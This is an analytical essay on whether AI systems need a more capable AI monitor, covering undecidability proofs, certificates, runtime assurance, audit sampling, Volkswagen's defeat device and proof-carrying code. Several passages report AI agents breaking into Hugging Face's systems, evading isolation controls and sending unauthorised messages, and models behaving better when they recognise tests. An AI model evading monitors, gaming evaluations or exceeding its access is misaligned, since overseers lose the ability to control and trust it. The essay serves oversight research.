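But the theorem applies only if the robot can consult the module and, when memory is limited, only if the module can run within a robot's time and memory limits. So it does not cover a monitor that hides its verdicts from the robot, or one that needs a far larger computer. Secrecy and a larger computer may help a monitor, though neither makes it better at the robot's own task.

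Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, consider a verifier that can also test the robot. It reads the robot's program, tests the robot for a limited time in situations the verifier chooses, and then gives a verdict on all the robot's future behaviour. The robot in the proof waits until the test is over. It then breaks the rule if the verdict is "obeys" and never breaks it if the verdict is "does not obey", so the verdict is wrong either way. The proof assumes that a verifier which answers "does not obey" would have given that answer whichever test it had chosen. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen concede that this is quite a strong assumption.

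They go too far in concluding that "ethical governors", programs that keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs, cannot exist. Their verifier has to predict what the robot will do, but a filter between the robot's planner and its motors can read each finished command and block the forbidden ones without predicting them. Runtime assurance, in which a simple program takes over near a fixed limit, also acts while the machine is running. Such a filter works only if the rule lets it tell from the command itself whether the command is forbidden.

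### Confirming a breach and confirming compliance

Most of these results concern checkers that must always answer yes or no. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks the more useful question of what evidence could ever settle. In this preprint, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. Every verdict needs a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a simple procedure can check. If a program opens a safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate of the breach, because anyone can confirm the breach by running the program for 5,000 steps.

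Pérez-Acle compares three rules for a program: it must never open the safe, it must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives, and it must eventually answer every customer.

| Rule | Can certificates confirm every breach? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for both memos | No | No |
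| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first *T* steps only | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case at about the cost of running the program for *T* steps |

The asymmetry is clearest in the first rule. Once the program opens the safe, nothing it does later can undo the breach. But a program that has kept the safe closed for a million steps may open it at the next one, and no kind of certificate can rule this out for every safe program.

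Secrecy is harder to check. If one report begins with 0 and the other with 1, the leak is certain. If one report reads 0 and the other is still blank, the second run may have stopped for good, which would reveal the memo, or it may be slow. An observer who could see that a program had stopped could confirm more leaks. With the third rule, an answer today does not show that the next customer will get one, and a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

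Pérez-Acle's clearest example is a very short program. It checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as in 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. If it ever reaches one that is not, it opens the safe.

Whether this program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. In the preprint, the program passed every test of up to a million steps, the longest of which examined every even number up to 2,000,004. The same kind of test caught a comparison program at step 1,001; that program was built on the false claim that every square is below one million. A gatekeeper who understood every line of the Goldbach program would still not know whether it was safe.

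A proof of the conjecture would be a certificate for this program. But no set of certificates can cover all safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can therefore never approve this one, so the search fails and the program never opens the safe. The program is safe but has no certificate. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of four simple checkers, and no checker approved the program written against it.

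### Time limits and random programs

A time limit makes the problem decidable. If a program may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in a sealed test environment for an hour and see whether it opens the safe.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both always right and much faster than that. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. If the checker answers after ten minutes, the program has fifty minutes left to make the verdict false. The program runs out of time only if the checker takes roughly the whole hour. In a simulation with eight checkers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, the checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong, at every limit, about the program written against it. These included one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for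 the forbidden command.

The rehearsal proves whether the program will obey only because the safety rule in this model covers a single run with a fixed input. A real AI agent reacts to emails and web pages that nobody can supply in advance, so a rehearsal without violations would be weaker evidence that it will obey.

The question is also decidable for a program with limited memory, but answering it can take too long to be practical. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it is repeating itself and never will. With 300 bits, enough for less than 40 characters of text, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

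All of these proofs rely on programs built to cause trouble. To see how often ordinary programs do so, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. A test that watched the first 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length and 30.2% at the longest. Watching 16 steps cut the misses at the longest length to 2.9%, and 32 steps cut them to 0.2%. At 64 steps the test missed two programs, and at 128 steps none. (Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true status he could not establish.)

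The secrecy test did not improve in the same way. However long it ran, it wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless report for both memos but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one report was longer than the other.

These percentages don't apply to AI agents, which aren't random strings of instructions. But they suggest that the hard cases are mainly programs designed to defeat the checker. A short test may be enough for a carelessly written program, but an AI system trying to get past its monitor could write a program much more like the ones in the proofs.

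### Whether the theorems call for an AI monitor

An AI system that runs on a computer is an algorithm, so undecidability limits it like any other checker. Neither greater capability nor randomness removes that limit. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could be turned into one that is always right, which is impossible. So the theorems support premise 3 only if "check" means giving a correct verdict on every possible program. No AI can do that either, so the theorems count equally against step 4, that AI systems must supply the knowledge instead.

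Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so just as impossible to certify. A chain of ever more capable supervisors therefore never ends in a certified one. That may be true of supervisors that must judge every program correctly, but a supervisor allowed to reject any program it cannot judge may be very simple.

One result does seem to support premise 5, on capability, but it concerns the checker's memory rather than its skill. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory must itself have roughly that much memory or more. Melo and colleagues similarly say that verifying a computer would take a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to verify it. With enough memory, the checker could simply run each program until the program repeats a state, which takes no skill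 at the program's task. The memory requirement also arises only because the checker must be right about every program of that size, including programs that contain a copy of the checker.

A more capable AI could help in a different way, by finding certificates for more programs. For example, an AI that proved Goldbach's conjecture would give the gatekeeper a certificate for the Goldbach program. But a simple program can check a proof that a strong system has written.

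The theorems also concern all possible programs at once. Any single program either obeys or does not, and sometimes it is easy to tell which. A regulator can require makers to submit programs of a kind it knows how to check, so it does not need a method that works on every program.

Learning makes this harder, as the Etzionis feared. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour. But his proof covers arbitrary changes, as Rice's covers arbitrary programs. A maker can allow only types of change already known to keep the system obeying the rule, or an authority can check each new version before release.

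### Programs built so that people can check them

Melo and colleagues start from the same impossibility result but are more hopeful. They argue that developers should build systems from parts and operations they have already proved to have the desired property, rather than try to prove compliance afterwards for an arbitrary system. They particularly want systems that always halt.

Many neural networks already stop after a fixed amount of computation for each answer, because the input passes through a fixed number of layers, each with a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle a checker can try them all. For a speed limiter that receives the car's speed and the legal limit as 8-bit numbers, this means 65,536 cases, which a computer can test in well under a second. A text prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each has more than 10²⁴⁰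 possible forms, which is too many to test.

A system is no longer guaranteed to halt once developers put a language model in a loop, as they do to make an agent that keeps acting until it decides its task is finished. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limits of around 2⁸⁰ steps and about 32 final states, few enough for a group of specialists to examine one by one. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about two weeks to perform 2⁸⁰. The drawback is that the agent must stop at the limit even when its work is useful and unfinished.

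Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but this is true only if the inputs are also limited. The railway software always halts quickly, yet no algorithm can decide whether some signal string of unlimited length would misdirect a train. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that an exhaustive check covers one fixed finite system, and a system that modifies itself may become a different one. Neither objection affects the proposal for a system with fixed inputs, a fixed program and a counter.

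Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, which is to filter the output. A "judge" program checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a harmless default answer. What the combined system returns therefore always passes the judge's check, however the model inside it works. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. A judge for a speed limit is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for a standard such as due care.

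A gatekeeper can also avoid this problem with a conservative list, one that is checkable and includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may turn away other safe programs, so it does not have to sort every program correctly. The Linux operating system's eBPF verifier works this way. Users can add small programs to the core of the system, but only if the verifier can prove them safe. It would reject the Goldbach program whether or not the conjecture is true, but few users would need that program.

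How many obedient programs a list rejects depends on the rule and on the checker. Pérez-Acle tried very crude lists on all machines with three to five internal states. For the safe rule, the list admitted only machines with no command to open the safe. It accepted 71.9% of the three-state machines that obey the rule, but only 47.3% of the five-state ones. For secrecy, the list admitted only machines that never publish anything, and the corresponding figures were 35.3% and 10.9%. Better methods were tested on 483,641 very short programs. They reached a verdict on 98.2% of them for the safe rule, and on 42.6% of those whose status was known for secrecy, with no errors on either rule.

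Regulators can also change the rule. Pérez-Acle advises them to require a visible act by the program, because a finite record can confirm such an act and nothing that happens later can revoke it. For example, "never trade without permission" could become "publish a signed permission before the first trade", which the program has complied with once the permission appears.

This approach is limited because a finite record covers only finitely many occasions. The rule "publish a permission before *every* trade" still covers an unlimited future, although an exchange could enforce it by refusing each order that arrives without a permission. The new wording also changes what the rule protects, since a trading program can publish a valid permission and then make a ruinous trade.

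### What complexity theory adds for neural networks

A neural network with a fixed input size is a finite object, so questions about it are usually decidable. Complexity theory studies how much computation it takes to answer them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results of this kind. For networks built from a common type of unit called ReLU, verifying even simple properties is *NP-complete*. In the worst case, the computation needed by every known method for such problems grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

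Each unit in a ReLU network either passes its signal on or outputs zero, so a network with 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, patterns of active and inactive units. A bad output might occur under only one of them.

Current language models are transformers, and Großmann reports a much worse result for one simplified type of transformer. Verifying its simple properties is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. He also cites a result that deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem for networks that compute in a single pass, and undecidable for designs that can run any program.

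Großmann concludes that general guarantees of alignment are unattainable, but notes that these are worst-case results and that narrow guarantees may be possible for restricted systems. The results don't show whether the networks that companies build are among the hard cases. They also give no reason in principle to prefer a more capable checker, since the worst case is as hard for an AI as for any other program. However, a cleverer search may well succeed more often on ordinary networks.

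The asymmetry between breach and compliance also appears here, in a milder form. Finding an input that makes a ReLU network break a rule may take an enormous search, but once someone has found one, anyone can confirm the breach by running the network on it. Nobody knows an equally quick way to confirm, for every compliant network, that no such input exists.

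## What people and ordinary software can monitor

The theorems cover every possible program, but inspectors have to check particular systems with limited staff and time. For inspectors, premise 3, that people and ordinary software cannot check compliance, is a practical claim. Ordinary software here means programs that follow fixed instructions and do not learn, such as the one in a speed camera. The best evidence for premise 3 comes from systems that act too fast or too often for people to follow.

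### Minutes of trading, months of investigation

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. A large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, though the same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell that many. Other fast programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume further. The contract's price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the official findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

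The US regulators of shares and futures, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated the crash. Their staffs published preliminary findings twelve days after it and joint findings after nearly five months, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). For the preliminary report alone, the SEC analysed trades in over 19 billion shares. It also analysed the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

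The investigators still missed a case of market manipulation. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, including some on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash. An order that a trader plans to cancel looks like any other when it arrives, so regulators have to infer intent from a long pattern of trading.

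The selling program itself was easy to understand, but thousands of programs were reacting to one another within fractions of a second, and nobody could have followed this live. People with ordinary software reconstructed most of what happened afterwards.

### More output than people can read

Programmers usually submit each change to their company's software as a *pull request*, which a colleague is supposed to read before the change goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

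Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and any slow decline in quality. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may see smaller effects.

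In a given month, an author's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as their other changes. This suggests the reviewers were mainly short of time, though it doesn't show that they understood what they approved.

A wider survey of public code found a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators" of AI agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A few very heavy users of AI may therefore account for much of the unreviewed code.

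Reviewers can use AI too, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that this removes the problem of volume. Its interviews suggested that the teams adopting AI reviewers are those with too much to review. Most developers in the survey used AI as an aid, with 79% using it to understand changes or guide their review and 89% checking whether AI comments on the changes were valid.

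Anthropic's AI agents make far more decisions than people could read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. At ten seconds each, reading a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for more than 17,000 people.

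At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every action before an AI agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system checks activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week go to human reviewers. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how many violations the monitors missed.

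### A break-in that the victim reported first

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, and acknowledged this publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

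This is evidence for premise 3, but the speed of the agents explains only part of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. Better communication between people might have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face could report the intrusion without access to the agents' reasoning because the intrusion affected its own systems.

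### Runtime assurance

A monitor doesn't always have to understand what it monitors. Runtime assurance, the takeover by a simple program near a fixed limit, is an example. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the best-known design, called the Simplex architecture. Applied to a self-driving car that must not hit a wall, it works like this:

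1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command such as "accelerate".
2. A monitor reads the car's position and speed and calculates whether the car could still stop in time after carrying out the command.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, a switch hands control to a backup controller, which brakes.

The monitor has to act before the car reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. The braking term in the following-distance formula gives a stopping distance of 48 m for a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 3 m between checks, so the backup must start braking about 51 m from the wall, or slightly earlier if the car may be speeding up.

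The calculation uses only distance, speed and braking power, so it doesn't depend on the main controller's size or what it has learned. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking the safety program does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when that controller changes. For limits of this kind, this answers the Etzionis' worry about machines that keep learning.

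Fighter aircraft have used this method since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency climb now. If that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain on a stored map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

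In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor recognised the danger in time and shouted at him over the radio to recover, but had no way to control the student's aircraft. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

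Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their counts leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. The laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* also describes a confirmed save of an F-22.

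Auto GCAS cannot fight or land, so it is far less capable than the pilot it overrides. Its designers had to turn "do no harm" into conditions that a program could check, such as not activating during landing or aerial refuelling. They ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said a single false alarm would probably make them do so. To set the timing, engineers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on these flights, they decided the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

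A backup usually needs thorough testing in advance, but this requirement can be relaxed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which neither the main controller nor the backup has to be proved safe beforehand. While the system is running, a checker calculates where the backup's planned manoeuvre would lead and falls back on the last plan that passed if the new one fails. The checker does not have to devise manoeuvres itself. In simulations, groups of F-16s under neural-network control avoided collisions although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

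The guarantee from runtime assurance holds only if the sensors work, the equations match the real machine closely enough, and there is a safe state to fall back on, such as a parked car. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most existing filters for self-driving cars deal with collisions and road boundaries. They would not stop a car from driving safely into a restricted area, though a program with a map of restricted areas can check for that too.

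A more serious problem is that a simple safety program can limit a cunning system only if the system cannot tamper with the program, its sensors or the switch. An aircraft does not try to corrupt its own terrain map, but OpenAI's agents got round the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet.

### Trading halts and tamper-resistant logs

A simple program helped to end the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because further trades could have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which then traded at a penny, so US regulators introduced halts for individual shares as well. Another safeguard stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before the last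 part of the day.

A program can halt trading without determining why prices are falling. It cannot identify anyone who broke a rule, since a 7% fall is not an offence. The halt limits the damage and gives people time to look for the cause.

To find the cause, investigators need records that nobody has altered. One common way to detect alterations uses a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a text and that changes if the text does. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the change, the culprit would have to rewrite every later entry too, and an outsider who had kept a copy of the latest hash would still notice.

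This protects entries once they are written but does not make them true or complete, so a separate device, such as the gateway that carries all network traffic, should write the log. Somebody must also read it. According to OpenAI's timeline, one of its agents first sent another an unauthorised message on 12 May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How many cases to sample

People do not have to read a whole log to find out whether breaches are common. Suppose that a share $p$ of a system's decisions break a rule, and an inspector picks $n$ decisions at random. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

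$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of decisions are breaches, an inspector who samples 299 decisions has a 95% chance of catching at least one breach, because the chance that the sample contains none is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 0.05. In general, if a fraction $p$ of decisions are breaches, the inspector needs to sample about $3/p$ decisions for the same chance. The table is based on ten seconds of reading per decision.

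| Share of decisions that break the rule | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a breach | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 83 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 8,300 hours |

The number of cases an inspector needs to read hardly depends on the total number of decisions, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. For a breach rate of one in 47,000, the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocked decisions, an inspector would need to read about 141,000 cases, even if the agents had made a billion decisions. This would take one person roughly 390 hours, or about ten weeks.

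These figures apply only if the inspector recognises every breach in the sample. An inspector who spots only half of them needs to check 598 cases to detect a 1% breach rate. Inspectors may spot far fewer than half of the subtle faults in code, and ten seconds would be far too short to find them.

Sampling is also bad at catching rare but disastrous breaches. If one decision in a billion is a breach, a sample of 141,000 has about a one in 7,000 chance of including it. Random checks therefore suit rules that society can tolerate being broken occasionally, such as those on routine purchases, but they are not enough for a rule against releasing a dangerous pathogen.

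### Volkswagen and the recognition of tests

Sampling also fails if a system can tell which cases people will check. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that did this, known to regulators as a *defeat device*. Regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a standard pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emission controls fully during tests and weakened them on the road.

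In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University, commissioned by a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, mostly kept to the limit.

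Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulator tested again and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, the company admitted that it had installed defeat device software. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The university team found the problem without reading the cars' code. Its measurements did not by themselves prove an offence, because the limit formally applied to the laboratory test and a separate US rule banned defeat devices. But they showed regulators where to look, and the regulators then got the explanation by threatening to withhold approval.

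AI models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, presented models with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at telling them apart, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models in the study are more than a year old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current ones do.

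In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they were more aware of being tested. A good score in such a test may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use.

Examining real work is the AI equivalent of a road test. If an inspector draws a random sample from the log after the agent has acted, the agent cannot predict which actions the inspector will read. It might still hide a breach well enough to fool any reader, but it cannot choose to behave well only in the sampled cases.

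Regulators cannot check for the gravest acts by waiting for them to happen. They can let a diesel car pollute for an afternoon to measure its emissions, but they cannot wait to see whether an AI system will attack a power grid. For such acts, inspectors have to rely on staged tests, which a model may distinguish from real use, and on barriers that stop the act even if the model attempts it.

### Rules that can do without an AI monitor

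Premise 3 is false for rules that set measurable limits. Ordinary software can enforce limits on speed, height above the ground, money spent or network addresses contacted, and it can do so faster than any person. This works only if instruments can measure the limited quantity before harm occurs and the AI system cannot tamper with them. The check stays the same however complex the system is, and even if the system keeps learning.

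Many rules about visible outcomes, such as exhaust fumes or unpaid bills, also don't require a more capable AI to check compliance. People can measure these outcomes directly or check a random sample, as long as some breaches can be tolerated before anyone notices them. But even a complete set of loan records would not establish whether the bank in the Etzionis' example had ordered the discrimination.

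The premise that enforcement needs a more capable AI is strongest when somebody must read and judge millions of actions, each before it takes effect. A person could decide whether one email is deceptive or one code change conceals a flaw, at least when the deception is not too clever. But no company could hire enough people to do this for every action of 30,000 agents, and simple software like a speed camera's cannot do it at all.

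## Whether an AI monitor must be more capable than the system it checks

A child who knows the rules of chess can referee a game between two grandmasters. She can tell whether each move is legal and whether the final position is checkmate, although either player would beat her in minutes. But she could not judge whether a queen sacrifice was a good move.

Premise 5 of the argument for AI monitors is that an AI system must be at least as capable as any system it checks. This is plausible for the queen sacrifice, because a weaker player misses possibilities that a stronger one sees and so cannot tell a brilliant move from a blunder or a trap. The usual reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a weaker player can still check whether a stronger player's move is legal.

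### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) with a small fraction of the arithmetic needed to compute it. The usual method of multiplying matrices A and B combines every row of A with every column of B. If both have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, for a total of a billion.

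Suppose that a powerful machine claims that the product is C. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list $r$ of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by $r$, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by $r$. If C is right, the two answers always agree:

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only a million multiplications, so one round of checking takes about three million. A small example shows how the test catches an error:

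$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The 51 should be 50. If the coins give $r = (1, 1)$, then $A(Br)$ is (41, 93) and $Cr$ is (41, 94), which exposes the error. The check misses the error whenever the second coin gives 0, which is half the time. For example, if the coins give (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43).

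A wrong C passes each round with probability at most 1/2, however many errors it contains. If every coin is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that coin changes the gap between the two answers in the entry's row, so at most one face of the coin can make the gap zero. A wrong C therefore passes all twenty rounds with probability at most $(1/2)^{20}$, which is less than one in a million. The twenty rounds take the checker about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

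The checker needs no special skill at multiplication and no knowledge of how the machine works, but it must keep its coin tosses secret until the machine has given its final answer. If the machine had access to $r$ beforehand, it could choose errors that cancel out.

### Questioning a stronger machine

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier asks unpredictable questions of a powerful prover that it does not trust. In a well-known example, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that their colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. If she is right every time, he can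 be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took.

The central technique checks a total over a huge number of cases. Suppose the prover claims that exactly N of the 2⁵⁰ possible settings of 50 switches open a lock. The verifier first turns the lock's rules into a polynomial that equals 1 for every setting that opens it and 0 for every other setting. N should then be the sum over all settings. The exchange goes as follows:

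1. The prover sends a short formula $g(x)$, which is supposed to give the sum with the first switch set to $x$.
2. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = N$.
3. It picks a random number $s$ from a large range and asks the prover to justify the value $g(s)$ as a sum over the remaining 49 switches.
4. They repeat this for each switch. At the end the verifier works out one value of the original polynomial for itself.

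A prover that lied about N must keep lying to stay consistent, and the verifier will almost certainly catch the lie in the final calculation. This takes the verifier 50 rounds, instead of having to check about 10¹⁵ settings.

In principle, a weak verifier could use an interactive proof to check that no input makes a neural network break a rule, because this is a claim that the number of such inputs is zero. But interactive proofs reduce the verifier's work and leave the prover with at least as much as before. The prover would still have to add up all the cases, which no computer could do for a large network.

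### Code that comes with a proof

The eBPF verifier in Linux has to determine whether a program is safe, and it rejects some safe programs because it cannot establish that they are. Under *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's work in the 1990s, the supplier has to deliver the program with a formal proof that it obeys a stated rule. The recipient then runs a small program that checks the proof line by line.

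*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people could use programs written by AI systems they do not trust if each program came with a proof that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what the code must do. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. The checker for a system called Metamath is about 300 lines of code, can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics, and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and would keep people in charge of the specification.

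In mathematics, how capable a checker must be depends heavily on the form of the proof. Suppose an AI system writes two manuscripts, one with a proof in ordinary prose and one with a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check. The prose proof needs expert readers, who may miss a gap. For the Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim but does not have to follow the argument, so it matters much less if the AI is far more capable than the mathematician.

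### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about code does not show how the code will affect people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects, such as an upper limit on the chance of a certain harm. The guarantee requires three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, preferably a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

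For a car that must stop before a wall, the world model is the braking equation, the specification is that the car never touches the wall, and a little algebra proves that braking in time is enough to meet the specification. Guaranteed safe AI would extend this method to much more complicated systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. The result might also no longer hold if other drivers learned to behave more aggressively around such cars.

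*Provably safe systems* makes the bolder claim that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that won't run code without a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines that won't make designs without one. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. This is correct in principle for a computer considered by itself, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. The argument also doesn't cover the world outside the computer.

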